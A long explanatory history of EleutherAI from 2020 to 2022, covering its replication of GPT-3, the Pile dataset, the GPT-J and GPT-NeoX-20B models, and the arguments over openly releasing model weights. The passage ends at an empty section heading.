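# EleutherAI's 2021 one-year retrospective: volunteer AI research in public, and its founders' later paths on openness

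## What EleutherAI built in its first year, July 2020 to July 2021

EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had built but not openly released. On 7 July 2021 EleutherAI published *What A Long, Strange Trip It's Been*, a retrospective on its first year, which Leahy and Gao wrote with fellow members Eric Hallahan and Stella Biderman. By then the group had released a very large text dataset and several working language models, the largest of them about one twenty-ninth the size of GPT-3.

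GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and their trained values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and study its internal workings.

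*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design, and could often do a new task after seeing a few written examples, with no further training. OpenAI published the paper but withheld the weights. Outside developers could apply to use GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back but did not let them inspect the model's internals. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to the model itself.

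### From a joke to a server

The idea of building a public copy came up on a Discord server that belonged to Shawn Presser, a programmer and AI hobbyist. Leahy had tried to replicate GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version. After seeing a new paper on training very large models, he suggested that somebody try to replicate GPT-3. He later told VentureBeat that the suggestion was "something of a joke". A member who posted as bmk replied "this but unironically", and planning began.

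Discussion of the plans soon crowded Presser's channels, so the group opened its own server, LibreAI, on 7 July 2020. Some sources give 3 July, but Leahy and his co-authors, writing on 7 July 2021, put the founding exactly one year earlier. Later in July 2020, Leahy announced a new name, EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. In *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on how the group worked, Phang, Bradley and three other participants recalled that few early members came from academic machine learning. Most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers in other fields. Biderman, a mathematician who would later run the institute, joined that first summer because a friend thought she would like the people.

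The volunteers could act on the plan because Leahy still had free use of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, through a Google research programme that had supported his GPT-2 attempt. They called the project GPT-Neo, and EleutherAI's early website presented it as the group's flagship, a replication of the full 175-billion-parameter model.

The free chips took a lot of work to use. In 2020, using TPUs meant, in practice, using TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks. The models the group planned were also too big for a single chip, so the volunteers needed a second, more obscure library, Mesh TensorFlow, which divides a model's calculations among many chips. They found the documentation dreadful. Black discovered that two commands with almost the same name did different things, and reported this to the server in capital letters. The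 volunteers spent months of evenings on problems like this before the first sizeable model trained properly.

### The Pile

The EleutherAI volunteers also needed text to train on, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data either. Most developers of large models relied on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008 and contains a lot of rubbish. After looking at some of it, the volunteers decided to assemble their own collection, which they called the Pile.

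*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the dataset's size as 825 GiB, or about 886 billion bytes; the "800GB" in the paper's subtitle is a round figure. The text came from 22 datasets, 14 of them new. A cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl made up 18% of the mixture, biomedical articles from PubMed Central 14% and a set of books 12%. Scientific preprints and computer code also made up large shares. Smaller portions included American court opinions, patent descriptions, YouTube subtitles, the proceedings of the European Parliament, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system and emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The compilers repeated the sources they thought best, so one pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

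Gao and colleagues reasoned that more varied training data would produce a more broadly capable model. To test this, they trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered dataset also derived from Common Crawl. The models trained on the Pile were better at predicting every part of it, which was largely to be expected, since only they had trained on such material. Their better results on separate language tests were more informative.

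One component, the 101 GiB Books3, came from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated books. Presser, who hosted the server where EleutherAI started, had made the copy available. Gao and colleagues named the source in their paper. Copyright disputes over Books3 followed in 2023.

The dataset went online on December 31, 2020, and the preprint, a version of the paper posted before peer review, followed the next day. The preprint had twelve authors.

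### The CoreWeave deal

On 2 January 2021 Biderman announced a partnership with CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that had moved into renting out computing power. The group needed a partner because its members had calculated, according to VentureBeat, that training a model on the scale of GPT-3 would take more than two years on the TPUs Google was lending them.

CoreWeave agreed to supply enough graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use, to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the weights for anyone to use, and distil the model, which means training a smaller model that imitates it and costs less to run. Neither would pay the other, and Biderman pointed out that EleutherAI had planned to publish the weights and distil the model anyway.

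CoreWeave's motives were partly commercial. *Language Models Want to Be Free*, an early 2021 news item in The Batch, reported that the company intended to host the finished model for paying customers. In effect, it was lending hardware to get a product that only Microsoft and OpenAI could then offer, and Biderman told members of the server that CoreWeave was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". The volunteers started a new codebase, GPT-NeoX, for the GPUs, which relied on a free software library from Microsoft. Leahy told both outlets that the big model might be ready as early as August.

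### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

While developing GPT-NeoX, the group used the idle TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models on the Pile, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers regarded both as practice runs and more or less forgot about them. The models stayed on hard drives for months until Black announced their release on 21 March 2021.

The reaction surprised everyone on the server. *Wired* ran an article, and downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, passed 100,000. The group had been so focused on building something far more ambitious that it had not noticed how little else was available to the public.

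By the spring, GPT-NeoX's code could handle a model of 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage kept CoreWeave from getting the chips. So the volunteers went back to TPUs to train a model bigger than GPT-Neo. Ben Wang, whom VentureBeat credited with leading the work, wrote a new codebase on JAX, a newer Google library that had since become usable and spared him most of the difficulties of Mesh TensorFlow. With advice on experiment design from Aran Komatsuzaki, Wang trained GPT-J-6B, a model of 6 billion parameters, and the group released its weights in early June 2021. Training took about five weeks, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, and covered 402 billion tokens.

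A natural comparison for GPT-J is the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller versions OpenAI trained for its 2020 paper. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the technical description that accompanies the weights, gives the scores. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the sensible continuation of a short description.

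| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 62.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 67.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 6.05 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2% | 78.9% |

GPT-Neo had trailed the GPT-3 version of its own size by five to seven points, despite using about 40% more computation. GPT-J nearly closed that gap. The overall picture is clear enough, though the comparison is a little rough, because OpenAI and EleutherAI each measured their own models and some test questions may have been in the training text on both sides. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its API in several sizes without disclosing what they were, and EleutherAI inferred from test scores that the one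 called Curie was probably the 6.7-billion-parameter version. If that is right, anyone could now download for free a rough equal of one of OpenAI's mid-range commercial products.

The full GPT-3 had 29 times as many parameters as GPT-J and had taken about 21 times as much computation to train. GPT-J took five weeks to train, so at the same pace GPT-3 would take about two years on the same chips, which agrees with the group's own estimate from the previous winter. A model that large is also harder to run. GPT-J's weights fit in a little over 12GB of memory, which one good graphics card can hold, whereas the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 need at least 350GB and therefore a whole rack of specialised hardware. But GPT-3 scored almost 13 points higher than GPT-J on HellaSwag, and Brown and colleagues had found that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which made GPT-3 famous,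 improved especially fast as models grew.

Jack Clark, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, still took the release seriously. In *Import AI 253*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2021) saw it as a sign that many different groups would soon be building and spreading AI on their own terms. He was puzzled that Google was providing computing time for copies of a rival's model and had hardly acknowledged doing so. EleutherAI, by contrast, had at least explained in public why it released models. Clark did not agree with every argument it made but was glad to be able to read them.

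EleutherAI was no nearer its original goal in July 2021. It wrote in its second retrospective that GPT-NeoX was still "a pipe dream" at that point, and Leahy was warning people on the server that every request for a completion date would push the date back by a week. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX model in February 2022.

### Proteins and pictures

EleutherAI's volunteers also worked on biology. On the day of the CoreWeave announcement, two members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, started to replicate AlphaFold2, a system from Google's sister company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists and chemists joined them, and by June the group was large enough to move to its own server. The replication was unfinished at the time of the retrospective.

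The art channel had a slower start and at first held mostly obscure German memes. That changed after OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Members used CLIP to steer image generators towards a written description, and one of them noticed that adding "unreal engine", the name of a video-game graphics system, made the results look much better, presumably because those words appear in captions of polished images on the web. In another channel, originally for laughing at the output of early GPT-Neo models, a member with the handle BoneAmputee connected a bot to some of the group's idle GPUs so that anybody could request a picture. The bot had made more than 35,000 pictures by July 2021.

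### The retrospective as a source

Most of what outsiders know about this year comes from its participants, and the retrospective is the fullest account they left. It is a birthday post that tells much of the story through chat messages, with memes in between, and not every line is meant literally. For example, it includes a joke announcement from early April 2021 that EleutherAI was changing its name to GooseAI and would devote itself to a "Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine". The joke is confusing in hindsight because CoreWeave and a partner opened a real service under the GooseAI name in early 2022.

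The post is reliable on dates and hardware. Its account of the CoreWeave terms matches what Leahy told reporters that winter, and its claims about GPT-J match the published scores. It is weaker evidence of what belonging to the group was like, for which it offers testimonials from ten members.

Several of the ten describe a change in their lives. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, found his first stable job largely through friends he had made on the server, where he also started thinking about AI safety. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the group through a Reddit post, spent the next month collecting and processing data, and became an author of the Pile paper. Hallahan, an undergraduate, had only meant to watch, but five months later he was helping to build GPT-NeoX and writing papers. Janko Prester found a way to contribute because he didn't mind JavaScript, the programming language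 of web pages, which machine-learning engineers hate. Biderman credited the group with bringing her out of "a depressive funk". The year gave Leahy hope that a small group of friends could still affect how things turn out.

There is no reason to doubt any of this, and some of it can be checked. Golding's name is on the Pile paper, and Prester, who built the web demo for GPT-J, is in the model's credits. But all ten people who wrote testimonials have their names on something the group produced, and none of them tried EleutherAI and gave up. One of the ten, Horace He, touched on this when he said that many people turned up and offered to help, and then praised "the people who stick around".

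Phang and colleagues were more forthcoming in 2022. They reported that enthusiastic volunteers often drifted away without saying so, or delivered their work very late or never, which slowed projects down. They also knew of people with hardly any background in computer science who were leading research within weeks. Neither their paper nor the retrospective gives numbers, so it is impossible to tell how many newcomers had Golding's experience for each one who left after two weeks. The retrospective also has no list of abandoned projects. It includes jokes about crashes and bad documentation, but nothing about where Books3 came from or about the August date for a full-size GPT-3, which was then less than a month away.

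## Why EleutherAI released its models, and what it held back

A year before EleutherAI existed, Connor Leahy made a copy of GPT-2, but other people persuaded him not to release it. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Over the next nine months, the company released larger versions one at a time, up to the full 1.5 billion parameters, while looking for misuse. In its report on this "staged release", *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

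### The GPT-2 copy that stayed private

Leahy was then studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted on 6 June 2019, he estimated that the copy had taken him 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800, using chips Google lent him for free. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In a much longer essay, also posted on 6 June, he explained why he favoured release and asked readers to change his mind.

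Three people from OpenAI, including Jack Clark, talked with Leahy for an hour. He came away better informed but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, changed his mind with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones, or they would race each other to publish. On 13 June, Leahy announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the weights.

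He gave up little by withholding his copy, because it was bad. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, he compared the two models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the LAMBADA test, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. But somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and releasing it would have undercut his message about trust.

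His restraint made no difference to the spread of GPT-2. That August, two master's students with no experience of language modelling released their own copy. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many others could do the same, and that such models were also the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model in November. It had found little evidence of misuse, although it reported that people surveyed by its partners at Cornell University gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

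### The case for release

In its July 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI called safety research "a primary motivation" for its work. It referred readers to a companion post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, for its reasons, which it presented as three arguments.

One reason was that some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a scaled-up version of existing language models, built without any new scientific insight. Nobody understood how such a system might become dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so models of its size were safe to study in that sense. This left a period of unknown length in which researchers could learn from large models before they became a threat. Researchers would need the weights for interpretability work, and the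 models would have to be large because some abilities hardly show in small ones.

EleutherAI also held that withholding a copy of GPT-3 would achieve almost nothing. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that a simple, known method worked if the developer spent enough money. By the group's account, OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. Well-funded organisations in several countries were already training similar models, and if volunteers with donated computers could do it, "just about anyone" could. The group also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

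EleutherAI's remaining argument concerned disinformation. It called restricted access "security through obscurity", the computer security term for protecting a system by hiding how it works instead of fixing its weaknesses. It described language models as a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had not banned Photoshop and would have to learn to cope with machine-written text too. It also argued that a company could put its model behind a paid API and claim to have contributed to safety without doing anything about troll farms or recommendation algorithms.

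The only limit the post set was that EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 165,000 times the size of GPT-J. EleutherAI gave no rule for models between these sizes, so the limit could not have stopped any release the group was able to make.

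The post does not address Shlegeris's 2019 argument that each release would strengthen the habit of releasing models. Saying that GPT-3 was neither dangerous nor hard to copy does not answer him, because he had not claimed that GPT-2 was either. The quadrillion-parameter limit comes closest to a reply, and it amounts to a promise to change the habit when it mattered.

### What researchers did with the weights

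Some alignment researchers had told Leahy that GPT-2 was good enough for their purposes and asked him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He thought this missed the point, because he had learned most of what he knew by building large models and studying them closely. In a 2022 interview he also gave the examples of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had used GPT-Neo models, and David Bau's research group, which had used GPT-J in a paper on editing facts stored in a model. He seems to have meant *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, Bau and two colleagues.

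Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact. They traced which layers matter when the model recalls the fact, then tested their answer by changing the fact there. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a matrix of weights inside one layer, W, as a memory that turns a "key" into a "value". The key, k, is the pattern of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model has just processed the subject of a sentence. Suppose the right answer is France and the researchers want the model to answer England. They work out a value, v, that would produce "England", and add a small correction Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The correction has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, which makes it about the simplest change possible to a matrix.

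The edits work, but ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. The model stores "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" separately from "the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark", so editing the first does not change the second. Even after a successful edit, the model still generates related claims that sound plausible but are probably false.

EleutherAI was right that customers of OpenAI's API could not have done this work, since it requires reading the numbers inside the network and overwriting some of them. But the work may not have needed a model as large as GPT-J. ROME also runs on the full-size GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019, and *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, still used that model for its main experiments. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which tried ROME on a different kind of network, used a later EleutherAI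 model, Pythia-2.8b, for comparison. After releasing its 20-billion-parameter model in 2022, EleutherAI also offered partly trained versions to anybody who asked, but it reported about a year later that it had not had one serious request.

### How hard GPT-3 was to copy

The claim about the 99% is harder to test because nobody has measured the damage, but the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied the speed of copying in 2022. Its *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* supports half of EleutherAI's argument. DeepMind had a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, close to the lead that OpenAI had reportedly expected. DeepMind and Google had not built one sooner mainly because they had not realised how useful it would be. The study's best guess is that GPT-3's appearance sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

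The other half, that just about anyone could do it, did not hold up. It took 23 months for anyone to offer the weights of an equally good model, when Meta let researchers download OPT-175B with its approval. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that until then only companies with more than $10 million in funding, alone or with academic or state partners, had built models in GPT-3's class. The only other group it knew to have tried to replicate GPT-3 was EleutherAI, which had not succeeded.

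The same researchers estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months), while Meta would have saved only two weeks on OPT-175B (one to six weeks) because its staff was larger and more experienced. These are one researcher's judgements and the intervals are wide, but it makes sense that published materials would help a weaker developer more than a stronger one. The study also found that late copies such as OPT-175B probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories, which already had better models. That finding supports EleutherAI's case for releasing its models. But the study also ranked free tools for training large models, which EleutherAI was publishing, among the main things that had helped others catch up. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile, which may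 have saved it a week or more.

### Troll farms and Photoshop

Many more people could run such a model than the few who could build one. Rethink Priorities estimated that using a freely available model of GPT-3's size to produce text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. Replicating GPT-3 cost Meta about $6 million in computing alone. So some people could afford to misuse a large model but not to make one, and for them it did matter whether someone released the weights. EleutherAI could dismiss this group only by assuming it would do less than 1% of the harm, and it offered no evidence for that.

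Leahy had told VentureBeat in early 2021 that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper to hire a troll farm. This looks wrong at the volumes in the Rethink Priorities estimate, since human writers probably couldn't produce 1% of the world's tweets for $410,000. But GPT-J was much weaker than the models in that estimate, and Leahy had a stronger case when he said that the price of convincing text would fall whatever EleutherAI did.

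Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, had criticized the Photoshop comparison two years before EleutherAI used it. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, he pointed out that people could learn to distrust photographs without losing much, because pictures were never their main way of telling each other things. Text is their main way, so if readers stop trusting short written comments from strangers, they have to give up anonymity, open forums, or both. Zelikman expected somebody to copy GPT-2 within months anyway. EleutherAI treated a restriction that others could get around as no restriction, but Zelikman thought OpenAI's refusal was still worthwhile because it gave lawmakers time to respond.

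A developer's planned delay can be cut short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, offering the model online before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. GPT-3's quiet first year was also weaker evidence than EleutherAI claimed. It suggested that a model of that size would not run out of control. But OpenAI could watch its customers and cut them off, so the year showed little about what people would do with weights that nobody could take back.

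### What the size limit left out

EleutherAI had defined its limit in terms of parameters, but within weeks one of its members, Katherine Crowson, who went by RiversHaveWings, gave existing models a new ability without training one. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released image generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into fixed categories. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to publish them only because they could not generate images outside those categories. Six days later Crowson had them generating images from written descriptions.

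The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step until a picture appears. Crowson steered them with CLIP, as members of the art channel had done with earlier generators. CLIP and the diffusion models were already public. The results were clearly worse than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's own text-to-image system, but the method needed tens of thousands fewer GPU-hours and ran in a free online notebook. EleutherAI recounted this with delight, writing that "the hacker known as EleutherAI had struck again". It also illustrates why a developer cannot judge a release by what the model does on the day it comes out. The companion post would have given Crowson no reason to wait, since the group had set no limit on techniques.

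In practice, the group did sometimes hold techniques back. Leahy said in the 2022 interview that EleutherAI had made at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which makes models much better at problems with several steps. The group published the idea later. Leahy did not name the other advance. He thought he had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, but he was not sure. The claim that EleutherAI was first rests on Leahy's word. If he was right, the group's unwritten policy was stricter than its written one, and it kept an important discovery secret even though it discussed its research on a public server.

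Leahy insisted that this had always been the policy. EleutherAI had argued for releasing particular models for particular reasons, and he strongly disagreed with groups that wanted to release everything. He said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake". He did not think it was one, because of the interpretability papers and what the work had taught him, but he did not consider people who disagreed unreasonable.

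### Alignment on the server

Accounts differ on how central safety was to the project. Huebner (2023), in *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, recalled that many core members thought alignment important but that it was at first "not the primary focus", and that they discussed it in one channel while they worked on other things. The retrospective emphasizes safety more, which may still be accurate, since people can build a model for the sake of safety research and spend nearly all their time building it. Leahy had also told VentureBeat months earlier that safety research was a reason for the project, so the group did not invent this motive for its anniversary.

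The discussions were open to anybody who joined the server. In the retrospective, EleutherAI quoted a visitor who found it "unexpectedly terrifying" that members would chat about a good benchmark result and then, just as happily, about AI taking the Earth apart. The single channel grew into many. Members ran an introductory course adapted from one by the researcher Richard Ngo, and an interpretability reading group that invited researchers to present their new papers. Some members won prizes in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

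The most substantial early product was Leo Gao's essay *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021). Gao reasoned that people write about the world, so a program that predicted their writing perfectly would have to model the world and the people in it. A program that only has to record whether a coin lands heads or tails can use a random number generator, but one that has to reproduce a detailed video of the toss does better by simulating the coin. In the same way, Gao argued, more varied training data makes it more efficient for a model to learn about the world and people the text describes than to memorise patterns in the text. That would be good for alignment, because researchers might then find human concepts inside the model, perhaps even a usable representation of human values, though he put the chance of that at about 10%.

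The essay warned that models might learn to reason suddenly. A model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add computing power, a regularity known as a scaling law. Gao thought this improvement might stop while models were still learning surface features such as grammar and place names, in which case they would never become dangerous. Or it might continue until only reasoning was left to learn. Training rewards correct grammar far more than correct logic, so models would learn to reason late and then quickly, with almost no sign of it in the error curve beforehand. "We're probably screwed if we don't plan for it", he wrote of that case. Gao also asked whether the essay was an infohazard, information whose spread could do harm. He used the companion post's argument to conclude that "that ship sailed" when the GPT-3 paper came out.

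Critics thought EleutherAI had helped speed up AI capabilities. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work, turned down its funding request because the group seemed to be doing mostly capabilities research, as one of the fund's managers later recalled. Others said its models and enthusiasm had drawn attention to scaling. Leahy replied that this was hindsight, and that everybody at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had understood what GPT-3 meant while only the alignment community had been slow. He said EleutherAI had given machine-learning researchers a place to take alignment seriously without embarrassment. By his count, four of the five core members who changed jobs because of the group had gone into alignment. All three founders did leave for alignment work, at Conjecture or OpenAI, which fits his account. But five people is a small sample, and Leahy decided which moves to credit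 to EleutherAI.

Michaël Trazzi, who conducted the interview, tried to add up the harms and benefits in a comment below it, counting the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as one unit. His total ranged from one unit of harm to more than three units of benefit, though he admitted that his way of combining the figures was not statistically sound. Trazzi was sympathetic to the group, yet he put the harm from publishing the Pile alone at between a tenth and two fifths of a unit, which contradicts the claim that the GPT-3 paper had done 99% of the damage. He scored GPT-J at about zero. Nearly all the benefit in his tally came from people who met on the server and changed their minds or their careers, and very little came from the model weights.

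## How the volunteer model fared, July 2021 to 2026

If Trazzi was right that EleutherAI did most of its good through the people who met on its server, how they worked there matters as much as what they released. Phang and colleagues described this way of working in October 2022 in *Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"*. EleutherAI did its research where anyone could watch, whereas many laboratories publish their code and results at the end of a project.

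### How a project ran

A project usually began with a newly published paper or a question left over from earlier work. One member would try a first experiment alone and, if it looked promising, ask for volunteers on the server. Once the plan was clear enough, the team could request time on EleutherAI's shared GPUs and perhaps a channel of its own. Newcomers could join or start a project without applying. Research discussion was public by default, and the only private channels were a few for administration and moderation.

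Members typed nearly everything and rarely held calls, so newcomers could search a project's whole history and people on opposite sides of the world could work on it in turn. Phang and colleagues found that outside researchers with similar problems dropped in to give advice. They also thought the joking tone of Discord, which people associate with video games, made members more willing to mention half-formed guesses and failed experiments. Failed experiments seldom appear in papers, so other researchers waste time repeating them. New ideas also spread quickly. After members shared a notebook for VQGAN-CLIP, their 2021 method for making pictures from written descriptions, other people soon produced many variants of it.

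All of this is plausible, but five EleutherAI members wrote the paper, and it gave no count of projects started or finished. Even its claim about beginners who were soon leading research rested on anecdotes.

EleutherAI acknowledged that volunteers drifted away and that working in public risked scooping, where somebody else publishes your idea first. Anyone could take an idea from a public channel without giving credit, and a rich laboratory could run the experiments faster. Members tried to protect themselves by posting minor findings on the blog and even citing their own tweets, but this did not always work, and the group accepted the loss. It also had no real solution for keeping dangerous ideas out of its public chat. It could think carefully before releasing a model, but nobody could review every message before it was sent. The group relied on its members' judgement, which works only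 if the person typing recognises the danger.

Phang and colleagues believed that EleutherAI was the only major laboratory working mainly in public. BigScience, a large collaboration, used an invitation-only chat service. LAION, which makes open image datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research in private threads and on a second, private server until it was ready to show the results. Keeping work private gives some protection against being scooped. BigScience also managed to release the language model BLOOM while working more privately than EleutherAI. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, the size EleutherAI had aimed for but never reached, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

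*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study by outside researchers based on interviews with the developers of 14 open language models, found that most teams develop a model with little help from others and then release it. It identified EleutherAI, BigScience and a newer project, Marin, as community-led exceptions.

### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

The largest model EleutherAI trained in this way was GPT-NeoX-20B. The GPU shortage delayed the hardware CoreWeave had promised, so the cluster was not ready until the second half of 2021. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the cluster as 96 GPUs in twelve servers. InfiniBand, a fast type of network, connected the servers. The volunteers had not used it before and needed two weeks to get it working well. They then asked on the Discord server whether everything was ready, heard no objections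 and started the run.

The volunteers had forgotten about storage. They wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so that researchers could later study how the model had developed, but the disk was too small. Rather than interrupt the run, they decided to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand whenever the disk filled up. They forgot to do so more than once, as EleutherAI admitted in its second retrospective, and the run crashed. A company would probably have assigned someone to this chore, but the volunteers had day jobs.

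They also left the training log public without announcing it, to see who would notice. The first outsider they know of to notice it was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom the other users ignored. The forum rediscovered the log more than a week later, on 18 November.

The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B noticed a bug in its public code only when the training run was too far along to restart. Two parts of each layer were supposed to share one normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, but the code gave each part its own. Smaller experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference to performance. Phang and colleagues had quoted the open-source saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow", but that depends on somebody checking the faulty code in time.

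### When to stop

EleutherAI had planned to release the model at the end of 2021. But the model was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so the group began a second pass through the same text. At the time, most developers stopped after one pass because they feared a model would start to memorise its training text instead of learning from it. Black and colleagues tested the model on text they had kept out of training and saw no such harm.

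The second retrospective gives the final count as 400 billion tokens and adds that this made GPT-NeoX-20B "the first chinchilla-optimal language model completely by happenstance". Chinchilla is a DeepMind model from a paper that came out two months after the run ended, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The paper asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model means halving the text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their prediction error, L, to a formula:

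L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. The best split keeps either of these two terms from growing too large. DeepMind estimated that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters should get 205 billion tokens. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

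The figure of 400 billion tokens is too low. According to Black and colleagues, the model processed 1,538 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each of 150,000 steps, or about 472 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI's public log, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, also runs past step 140,000, while the model would have reached 400 billion tokens by about step 127,000. The true ratio was therefore about 24 tokens per parameter, still close to DeepMind's recommendation.

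| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 300 billion | 23 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 402 billion | 66 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

But the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already had almost the same ratio in 2020, also by accident, because OpenAI trained every version on the same 300 billion tokens. "By happenstance" may also be an incomplete explanation. The published settings for GPT-NeoX-20B include a schedule for gradually reducing the size of adjustments to the weights, and it ends exactly at step 150,000. Developers normally fix such a schedule in advance, so the group had either planned for more than one pass or changed the schedule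 during training.

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter was also nearly optimal on the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. "Optimal" here means only the lowest error for a given training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run. Meta did this with LLaMA-3 8B. GPT-J was also small for the amount of training it received, which suited people who had only one graphics card.

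### A bug in the first impression

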